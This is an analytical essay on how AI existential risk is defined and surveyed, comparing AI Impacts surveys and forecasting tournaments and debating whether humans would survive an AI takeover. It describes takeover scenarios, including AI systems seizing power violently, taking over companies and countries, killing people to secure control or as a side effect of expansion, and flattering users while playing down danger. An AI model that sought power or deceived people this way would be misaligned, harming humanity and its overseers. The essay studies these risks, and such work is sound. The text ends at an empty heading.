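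A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that most of the work can wait, since people will understand the problem better once it has started and will have powerful AI to help them. They could also set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, so a world of slightly misaligned AI might not last long enough for people to gradually lose power. In a more worrying version that the essay also describes, people have time to respond but see no reason to, because they have come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. They also persuade themselves that the systems deserve resources for projects no human values.

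Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that the gradual accounts portray people as too passive. Almost all the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe makes things worse. In the past, people have fought back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union's labour protections might soften a shock that the United States would feel in full. Jedlička expects that fear of a technological singularity could cause an upheaval well before the technology exists, and that this upheaval could redirect or stop AI development.

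The early machine-breakers mostly failed, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that revolt will get harder as states come to rely on automated police and surveillance. But Jedlička's point about timing still holds, because people who resist early still have jobs, votes and money to resist with. Early resistance helps less if change is fast, since an intelligence explosion that took months would leave little time to build a movement. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever put it down.

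### Power, reversibility and welfare

Definitions of disempowerment tend to conflate losing power, losing the ability to regain it, and losing welfare, which don't always occur together. A patient under anaesthetic loses power for an hour and then regains it. A well-kept pet has no power and no prospect of any, but may have an excellent life. People in a free country can suffer terribly in a famine and still be able to vote the government out.

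Carlsmith's definition requires that people lose power and can't recover it, regardless of how well they live. Relative disempowerment is much the same, while absolute disempowerment also requires hardship. By contrast, the follow-up's test for collapse is whether the world stays very poor or very empty for a million years, regardless of who runs it.

Willing delegation is a harder case. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that a society of happy people, run expertly by benevolent AI systems, could look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day decide to leave the future to AI descendants it considers worthy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

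People who can still dismiss their AI systems have only delegated their power. If they knowingly give up the right to dismiss them, they lose power for good, but Carlsmith wouldn't count this as disempowerment because they intended it. The gradual account makes intention harder to judge, because each step can be voluntary even though nobody chose the result. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a company board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. The board still has the formal right to dismiss the systems, but if doing so would ruin the company, it is hard to say that the board is in charge.

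### The takeovers that a collapse test misses

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the follow-up for defining existential catastrophe as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. He thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. At that ratio, a 5% chance that takeover leads to extinction or collapse would imply a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe of any kind.

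Greenblatt saw no reason why the economy should collapse in a typical takeover. He expected it to grow enormously, and expected whoever was in power to keep some humans around. (In 2025 he went on to estimate how many people a takeover would kill.) He listed several takeovers that the definition would miss:

- AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources.
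- AI systems gain control of an AI company, then of a powerful country, and grow in influence without ever reaching a point where mass killing would help them.
- AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully, and end up with most of the world's wealth through their own work.
- AI systems keep people alive for purposes of their own and subject them to things they never agreed to.
- AI systems kill nearly everyone but freeze some people, and later give a restored humanity a moderate share of resources.

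In all of these outcomes, humanity loses control of the future. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful ones are, since everyone alive at the time could live a full and comfortable life. He also counted humanity's chosen successors as human, so he wouldn't consider a voluntary move to uploads a catastrophe.

A member of the follow-up's team replied that the team had wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria for a permanent dystopia or a loss of potential. The team liked one of Greenblatt's suggestions, to ask whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is a test of power, and it can be met while everyone is safe and well. Because a trusted AI system that people had deliberately put in charge might also meet this test, Greenblatt added that the systems must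 be ones nobody intended as successors, or ones that turned out badly misaligned.

### Four outcomes under four definitions

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares that wording with the others, assuming that everything happens before any deadline and that, in the second row, ten million people survive.

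| Outcome | Population under 5,000 | Extinction or collapse | "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Carlsmith's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they were seeking power |
| Billions die and survivors keep a sliver of resources | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if the AI systems were seeking power |
| AIs peacefully acquire nearly everything | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
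| People delegate to AIs they can dismiss | No | No | No | No |

If AI systems kill everyone, whether Carlsmith's definition applies depends only on why they did it. It applies if they were trying to gain or keep power that nobody meant them to have, but not if they were obeying a terrorist who ordered them to release a virus.

Whether the case with ten million survivors counts as a collapse depends on what world output includes. Suppose the AI economy grows to a million times the $100 trillion of 2022, and the survivors receive a billionth of it. They would share $100 billion a year, or $10,000 each, which is not far below the world average in 2022. There is no collapse if world output includes everything the AI systems produce, which is the reading that fits the term better. Counting only what people receive would put output well under the $1 trillion limit, which would be a collapse if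 it lasted. Under the AI Impacts wording, the loss of nearly all power probably counts as severe enough, but someone who judged severity by living standards could say that the survivors' situation was nothing like extinction.

That disagreement is sharper when AI systems acquire nearly everything peacefully, so that nobody dies and people may be richer than ever. Two researchers who expect the same future could give different answers about whether it is "similarly severe", depending on whether they are thinking about power or welfare.

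Carlsmith's definition doesn't clearly cover the peaceful case either. It applies if AI systems peacefully gained power that they sought against their makers' intentions, but not if they did as their owners asked and people lost influence through competition, as in the gradual account. A takeover that made everyone richer also probably wouldn't do close to $1 trillion of damage, though Carlsmith offered that figure only as an illustration.

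Delegating to AI systems isn't disempowerment under any of the definitions, as long as people can actually dismiss the systems. A forecaster would have trouble checking this, because it may not be clear whether dismissal would work until somebody tries it.

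## How estimates change with the definition

Whatever a person believes about AI, the probability they give for an AI disaster should logically fall when the event is defined more narrowly or the deadline is earlier. People's answers only sometimes follow this rule. The largest surveys and forecasting projects ran from 2022 to 2024, before today's AI systems existed, so their figures now mainly show what people thought at the time. They are still the best evidence on the effect of wording, because most later surveys have been smaller or have asked about something other than probability.

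### Three versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports a survey that AI Impacts began in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. Nearly every respondent gave a probability for a combined outcome, extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but AI Impacts randomly assigned each of them one of three versions of the question. One version specified how the outcome would come about, and another set a time limit.

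| Cause of the outcome | Time limit | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The version about inability to control AI describes a narrower event than the version with no specified cause, because it leaves out cases in which people keep control of their AI systems and use them to kill everyone. A consistent person therefore can't give the narrower event a higher probability, yet its median estimate was twice as high.

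Rounding explains much of this. People asked for a probability tend to write 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and rarely 7%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. In the first group, 47% answered 10% or more, so the middle person was among those who wrote 5%. In the second, 51% did, so the middle person wrote 10%. If two people in every hundred in the second group had written 5% instead, the medians would have matched. (One passage in the paper describes these shares as people who answered *above* 10%, but the abstract has "at least", and only that reading fits a median of 10%.)

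AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the more worried researchers were no more likely to get the second one, but random groups can still differ by luck. With groups of this size, the four-point gap between 47% and 51% has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so luck could have produced it. The second version also drew higher answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, when 149 people answered the first version with a median of 5% and 162 answered the second with a median of 10%. Those groups were small, and rounding could have exaggerated the difference again, but coincidence is less likely to explain a gap in the same direction in two surveys than in one.

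Chance is a less convincing explanation for why the answers to the narrower version weren't clearly lower. If researchers thought that a large part of the danger came from terrorists or from governments fighting over AI, the share answering at least 10% should have dropped well below 47%, but the margin of error allows for a drop of only about one point. Perhaps researchers think that nearly all of the danger comes from losing control. Or perhaps a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example of this effect in 1983. People gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than others gave to a flood that deadly anywhere in North America. The AI Impacts results fit both explanations.

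The 100-year limit lowered estimates, as it logically should. The share of researchers answering at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, which is probably too large a drop to be chance, though the median stayed at 5%. This is the cleanest available measurement of a deadline's effect, and the effect is small. Most researchers who saw a serious risk apparently expected it within a century. That fits their other forecasts, which together gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

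### How the form of the question matters

Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The answer format also mattered. Researchers who estimated how likely machines were to reach the all-tasks milestone within a given number of years put an even chance 34 years away, while those who estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability put it 17 years away.

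A fourth question, which nearly everyone answered, also mentioned extinction. Researchers were told to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and then to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An extremely bad result could include much more than extinction or disempowerment, and the researchers didn't have to allow for the chance that such machines never arrive. Both features should raise the answers, but the median was 5%, and only 38% of researchers gave at least 10%, the lowest share for any of the four questions. People may leave less for the worst result when they have to divide 100% among five.

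Research around the 2022 forecasting tournament found a far larger effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025 by survey lead Katja Grace, describes an experiment by the tournament's organizers. They showed people examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning at odds of 1 in 300,000, and then had them state the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people who had seen no examples and answered in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

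Grace doubts that this undermines the survey. As far as Grace knows, nobody has repeated the result, and it isn't clear that the lower answers are better. A researcher who meant 0.0001% would also be more likely to round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. And if thinking about unlikely events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines should have given the lowest numbers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. These are good reasons to think that most respondents weren't trying to express a one-in-a-million chance, but weaker evidence that 5% was a considered estimate. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, so for many people 5% may have been a way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

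### Why the answers can't be split

All three versions combined extinction with disempowerment, so an answer of 10% is the sum of two unknown numbers:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

A researcher who wrote 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment with survivors, or the reverse. The total shows only that their probability of extinction was between zero and 10%.

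Nobody can recover the two parts from the group's results either. In a group of three researchers, one might give 5% to extinction and 0% to disempowerment with survivors, another might do the opposite, and the third might give 0% to both. The median total would be 5%, but the median for each outcome would be 0%. A median of 5% for "extinction or disempowerment" therefore doesn't mean that the median for either outcome alone is 5%.

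AI Impacts deliberately chose the broad wording to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. Grace accepts that the answers therefore don't show how much of the probability researchers put on literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low. When respondents could explain their answers in writing, some mentioned outcomes other than extinction, but they didn't give separate probabilities for them.

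Even so, when the results came out in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described. Grace warns that shortening the outcome to "extinction" can mislead, particularly if people associate extinction and disempowerment with different causes. A reader might think of a virus, when many of the researchers might have been thinking of a slow loss of influence.

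### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed AI was an existential threat. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and said he would rather see research that assessed each risk and benefit in detail.

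The complaint about assumptions applies to the question with five possible results, but not to the three versions in the table. A researcher who thought that such machines would never exist could answer these three with zero. The medians were similar with and without the assumption, so it probably had little effect on the headline figure. Dietterich's point about careful analysis is stronger, because respondents didn't have to give reasons, and the gap of nearly 70 years between their forecasts for tasks and for occupations is hard to explain if they thought carefully.

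Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this deserves "at least one survey". According to the FAQ, people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried. The survey is strong evidence against that claim, even if the individual probabilities are poor. Grace doesn't regard the figures as reliable forecasts, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that justify closer study. Dietterich's view is similar, except that he would have done the closer study without the survey.

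Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. The version about inability to control AI loosely specified a cause, and its median answer was higher. More detail would make the question clearer, but it could also raise the estimates, because Tversky and Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it.

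Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median also stayed at 5% after AI Impacts excluded everyone who had thought about the subject more than a little. This makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the 5% figure. But AI Impacts also chose which fields to include, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that it had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

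### The 2022 tournament

The forecasting tournament shows the effect of severity more clearly, because the same people forecast two outcomes with the same cause and deadline. AI experts gave a median probability of 12% to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 3% to extinction (a population below 5,000). Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate for catastrophe was four times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' was about 5.6 times theirs.

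The two groups disagreed about how likely each disaster was, but had similar views about how much harder it would be to kill nearly everyone than to kill a tenth of humanity. Roughly speaking, both thought that most AI catastrophes would leave a great many people alive. Reporting the 12% figure as the chance of extinction would therefore overstate the experts' estimate by a factor of four.

Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the extinction forecasts: 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. The experts' median was eight times higher, but the true ratio could be very different. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and general experts on existential risk gave 4.75%. (Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters and 74 experts in all. This suggests that Hadshar's write-up of the tournament, which has 80 superforecasters and 89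 experts, has the two groups the wrong way round.)

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress on the short-term questions that have since been answered. That is a reason to distrust their dates, and some would probably give higher probabilities of disaster by 2100 today. It is less of a problem for the comparison between catastrophe and extinction. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than a forecaster expected, both probabilities may rise, but the forecaster could still think that one catastrophe in four would end in extinction.

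### The 2023 follow-up

In the follow-up project, the worried participants and the sceptics gave much closer estimates when the question covered a wider set of bad outcomes and a longer period. The worried group gave a median of 20% to AI causing extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For the wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40%, a third higher than the sceptics' 30%.

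It is tempting to conclude that the sceptics were worried all along, just about something milder than extinction. But the second question had a much later deadline as well as a wider set of outcomes, so the figures can't show how much either change contributed. There are four combinations of outcome and deadline, and this comparison uses only two of them:

| | By 2100 | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
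| Extinction or collapse | Worried 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Not in the comparison |
| Wider set of bad outcomes | Not in the comparison | Worried 40%, sceptics 30% |

A little arithmetic shows what the missing combinations could look like. Suppose the sceptics thought the risk of extinction or collapse was the same every year. A total of 0.12% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would grow to about 1.5% over 1,000 years:

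1 − (1 − 0.0012)^(1000/77) ≈ 0.015

On that assumption, the deadline would explain a thirteenfold increase, and the wider set of outcomes would have to explain most of the rest. But the sceptics might well have thought the risk was almost zero this century and much higher later, since they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future far later than the worried group did. In that case, the deadline could account for most of the increase, and the wider definition might have added very little.

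The same assumption fails for the worried group. A risk that reached 20% by 2100 and stayed at the same yearly rate would pass 94% within 1,000 years, well above the 40% they gave for a wider set of outcomes. They must have thought that most of the danger would come early, and that humanity would probably be safe if it survived the next few generations. The extra nine centuries therefore added much less to their estimate than they may have added to the sceptics', so the same correction for the deadline won't work for both groups.

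### What people have measured since 2025

In February 2026, 59 people gave their estimates before attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so such an outcome from a nuclear war or an engineered plague would count too.

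The closest earlier estimate is the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for the version with a 100-year limit. The summit figure is five times as high, but the wording isn't the only difference. Most people at the summit had chosen their careers because they considered these risks serious, and they answered more than two years later, after a great deal of AI progress. Both facts could have raised the figure. Including causes other than AI could also have raised it, though people who work mainly on AI risk may not have added much for those causes.

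Some participants gave incompatible explanations of what they took "disempowerment" to mean. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures that preserved few or none of humanity's values, so deliberately handing over to worthy successors would not count. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives now. One participant put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, though not necessarily bad.

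In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults separate questions about extinction and loss of control in a survey for Yahoo News, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Loss of control should get the higher figure because it is the broader event. But these figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so the ten-point gap may understate how different the two events seem to people. Someone for whom "somewhat likely" starts at a one-in-five chance could give that answer to both questions and still think loss of control twice as likely as destruction.

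Experts outside AI research also give different answers depending on how loss of control is worded. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili described respondents as very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But only a sizable minority feared a future in which it "slips out of our hands" with potentially very harmful consequences. An AI system that trades shares overnight without supervision could count as operating outside human control without being a takeover.

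### An open question about worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers without estimating probabilities. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers had answered in June and July 2024. When asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use at about 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and the effect on jobs at 7%.

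O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and they criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict as if they had privileged knowledge. The two surveys are compatible, though, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. When 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes. When AI Impacts ranked the developments by extreme concern, tenth place went to a scenario in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions. A person's greatest worry depends not only on a harm's probability but also on how soon it will come, whether anyone can prevent it and whom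 it will affect.

When a survey asks an open question, the people who sort the answers, not the respondents, decide what counts as existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues put 4% of answers under "alignment and control" and 4% under the concentration of power, both separate from existential risk. A researcher who wrote that humans might lose control of AI could have meant the end of humanity or a badly supervised hospital system. Even if every answer about alignment and control belonged with existential risk, the total would be about 7%, so it would still be true that few researchers put such risks first. The paper also makes the much stronger claim that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence, which doesn't follow from a question about their single greatest worry.

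The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. Grace's FAQ compares AI Impacts' response rate of 15% with 4% for the London survey, which is roughly the share of invited researchers whose answers the London team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share who started the survey. This is the fairer comparison, since AI Impacts' 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. Most of the researchers each team contacted didn't respond, and their views could differ from those of the people who did.

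*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the new survey measured a policy preference, while the 2023 survey measured which pace would make respondents most optimistic. Neither result can be converted into a probability of extinction. One researcher could want a slowdown to protect jobs, while another could expect a 10% chance of extinction but oppose a slowdown because they think less careful developers would take the lead.

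### How much comes from wording, deadline and respondents

The best comparisons change one thing at a time, though the one involving the summit changes several.

| What differs | Comparison | Medians |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the event | Tournament, AI experts: a tenth of humanity dies, or extinction | 12% and 3% |
| Severity of the event | Tournament, superforecasters: the same two events | 2.13% and 0.38% |
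| Cause of the event | AI Impacts: any AI advances, or inability to control AI | 5% and 10% |
| Deadline | AI Impacts: no limit, or 100 years | 5% and 5% |
| Respondents | Tournament, extinction: AI experts, or superforecasters | 3% and 0.38% |
| Respondents | Follow-up, extinction or collapse: worried group, or sceptics | 20% and 0.12% |
| Mostly respondents | Similar wording: AI researchers in 2023, or summit participants in 2026 | 5% and 25% |

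Estimates vary most with who is asked, by about eightfold in the tournament and about 170-fold in the follow-up. The second figure is weak evidence about experts in general, because the organizers chose the participants for their disagreement. But even the fivefold gap between AI researchers and the people at the summit is as large as the effect of changing the definition from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity to extinction.

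The severity of the event has the next largest effect, changing estimates four- to sixfold. That range covers only differences in the number of deaths. No comparable figure exists for the difference between extinction and disempowerment, because the surveys that mention both have combined them. A 100-year deadline makes little difference to AI researchers' estimates, but it could matter more than any other part of the definition for a sceptic who expects powerful AI centuries from now.

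The same change of wording can affect groups differently, so these effects don't simply multiply. In the follow-up, widening the outcomes and extending the deadline together doubled the worried group's estimate and multiplied the sceptics' by 250. There is therefore no standard rate for converting one person's probability of extinction into another's probability of disaster.

### An experiment that would separate them

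A split-sample experiment, in which random parts of one sample answer different versions of a question, could measure most of these effects directly. AI Impacts already used this method for the cause of the outcome and the time limit. It would need to be extended to the outcome itself, with three events:

- **Extinction:** AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000.
- **Disempowerment with survivors:** at least 5,000 people are alive, but AI has caused humanity to lose its influence over the future for good.
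- **Either:** one or the other has happened.

Each of the three events would appear with a deadline of 2100 and with a deadline of 3023, making six versions, and each researcher would receive one version at random. If two versions differed only in the event or only in the deadline, any difference between their estimates would come from that change or from chance.

The third event, "either", can be used to check whether people's answers add up. Extinction and disempowerment with survivors can't both be true on the same date, so the mean probability of "either" should equal the sum of the other two means. Medians don't add up in this way. If the means were 4% for extinction and 8% for disempowerment with survivors, but only 7% for "either", respondents would have neglected some possibilities when they saw them together, and the figures from earlier surveys with combined wording would probably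 be too low. If the mean for "either" were 12%, combined questions would at least be consistent with separate ones.

The experiment would be practical with AI researchers. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share who answer at least 10% would require just under 400 respondents per version, or about 2,300 in total, which is fewer than AI Impacts had in 2023. Detecting a six-point difference, like the one AI Impacts' 100-year limit produced, would require about 1,070 per version, or more than 6,000 in total.

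There are too few superforecasters and AI safety leaders to fill six large groups, so each of them could answer all six versions in a random order, with their first answer analysed separately in case it influenced the rest. The experiment could show whether a safety leader who estimates 25% and an AI researcher who estimates 5% still disagree when both forecast the same event by the same date. It couldn't show why the groups differ, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be sceptics.

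## Whether people would survive a loss of control

A forecaster who has estimated the chance of an AI takeover still needs another number to reach an estimate of extinction: the probability that everyone would die once AI systems held power. The formula used earlier for loss of control works for takeover too:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

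Suppose two researchers both put the chance of takeover at 20%. One thinks extinction would follow 25% of takeovers, which adds 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The other thinks it would follow 95% of them, which adds 19 points, almost four times as much. If both instead started from a 10% chance of extinction and ignored extinction without takeover, the first would have to believe that takeover was 40% likely, and the second only about 10.5%.

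Both views have serious defenders. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the risk from superintelligence for about two decades, conclude in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticized the 2023 follow-up for leaving out takeovers with survivors, published an estimate of about 25% the same year.

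### The case that everyone would die

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a system pursuing a goal over a long time in a world full of surprises has to keep finding ways around obstacles. People can be obstacles even if the system doesn't hate them. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who blocks the path is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. So is a person who might switch the system off or give it a different goal, because the ball would then stay at the bottom. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and influence, which people now hold.

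If humans have made one AI system that can take over the world, the survivors might also build a rival with different goals. Soares mentioned this in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, as a reason an AI system might kill people before it had any use for their resources.

Industrial growth could kill everyone even if no AI system saw people as a threat. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples. AI systems could boil away the oceans by using them to cool computers, or turn the planet's matter into space probes. Even if they left Earth alone, they would probably surround the Sun with collectors,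 leaving too little light for plants on Earth to grow.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system would spend energy on keeping people alive only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the energy, however little people need. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a trivial amount for a system that can harvest the energy of stars. But people leave plenty of easy things undone. Hardly anyone keeps exactly 41 stones in the house or makes sure that the nearest anthill has enough sugar. Food is also the smallest part of what keeping people alive would require. To keep Earth habitable inside a shell of solar collectors, the builders would have to leave a gap that followed the planet around its orbit and aim the collectors' waste heat elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares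 think this is probably possible, but it would take deliberate effort.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. This estimate already accounts for the chance that no takeover happens. If nearly all of the risk comes from takeover, the chance of takeover and the chance of extinction given takeover must each be above 90%, since their product can't be higher than either one.

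### The case for survivors

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt agrees that if AI systems had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. He disagrees about how likely it is that they would have no such reason.

He expects that AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. For comparison, a billionth of the world's economic output in 2022 was about $100,000, and humanity spends more than that on many obscure causes. On this view, even a very slight concern for people could be enough for AI systems to spare them.

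AI systems' concern for people could come from training. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which considers survival without power the more likely outcome, suggests that systems trained on human writing might end up caring about humanity roughly as much as people would care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not give the octopuses control of the future, but would save them from extinction if that took almost no effort or resources.

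AI systems might also spare people because someone else wanted them to. AI systems that expected to meet aliens who cared about humanity could keep people alive as something to trade. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do in return. An AI system might spare people out of caution if it suspected that it was in a simulation built to test how it treated them. These ideas are very speculative, and all of them depend on AI systems responding to such considerations.

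Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that slight concern would fail to save people at about 20%. That gives 85% × 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts the figure upwards, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of much stronger concern, and because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. This leaves a chance of about 25% that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity. He adds two other causes of death:

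| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases in which everyone does |
| AI systems that specifically want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth hasn't killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

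The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, and Greenblatt's total is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is 25% + 75% × 35%, or about 51%, which he gives as around 50%. This figure averages very different outcomes, including some in which almost nobody dies, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would die.

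The last row of the table depends on how capable the AI systems are when they take over. Killing people can make a takeover more likely to succeed, and Greenblatt thinks weaker systems would have more reason to do it because they would struggle to win otherwise. Overwhelmingly superior systems might not need to kill anyone, and might even benefit from keeping some human allies for a while. A very fast intelligence explosion could therefore make the takeover itself less deadly, but also bring forward the industrial growth that threatens everyone afterwards.

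### How much slight concern is worth

The 85% is the weakest part of this estimate. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why AI systems would care about people. One reader, who liked the structure of the argument, put the same probability at 10% to 15% at most. They gave about 1% to AI systems caring about people because of their training, about 1% to deals with humans in other branches of the universe who had kept control of their AI, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens.

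That change alone turns one side's conclusion into the other's. If there is an 85% to 90% chance that the AI systems don't care about people at all, and indifferent systems would leave nobody alive, then the chance of extinction given takeover is at least about 85%. With a 20% chance of takeover, the contribution to extinction risk rises from 5 percentage points to 17 or more. The result depends most on how much a future superintelligence would care about people, which is also the input with the least evidence, because no experiment has measured it.

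Even if AI systems cared slightly about people, they might not be willing to give up a small share of their resources to spare them. Suppose they could reach a billion galaxies, and the delay from sparing Earth would make them lose one. One galaxy is a billionth of the total, but it still contains something like a hundred billion stars. If every extra galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, they will spare people only if they value humanity's survival more than a whole galaxy. If extra galaxies become almost worthless after the first few million, even a faint preference for keeping people alive could be enough. The argument that people would survive therefore requires AI systems whose other wants have diminishing returns, or which care more than slightly about human survival.

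Greenblatt discusses other ways slight concern could fail to keep people alive. The AI systems might be impatient and see a month's delay as a large loss. Several systems might be racing to expand and unable to agree to slow down. Or the systems might never get around to acting on their concern. People and organizations are bad at carrying out small, easy priorities unrelated to their main work, though he thinks AI systems running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it.

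Direct trade between AI systems and people is a weaker hope. Economists use comparative advantage to explain why two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the theory assumes that both parties continue to exist. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky, points out that people sent horses to glue factories when the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. A superintelligence might likewise get more out of Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by leaving it to people and buying what they made. This objection doesn't affect Greenblatt's argument, in which the AI systems trade with someone else who wants people to survive.

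### Caring in the right way

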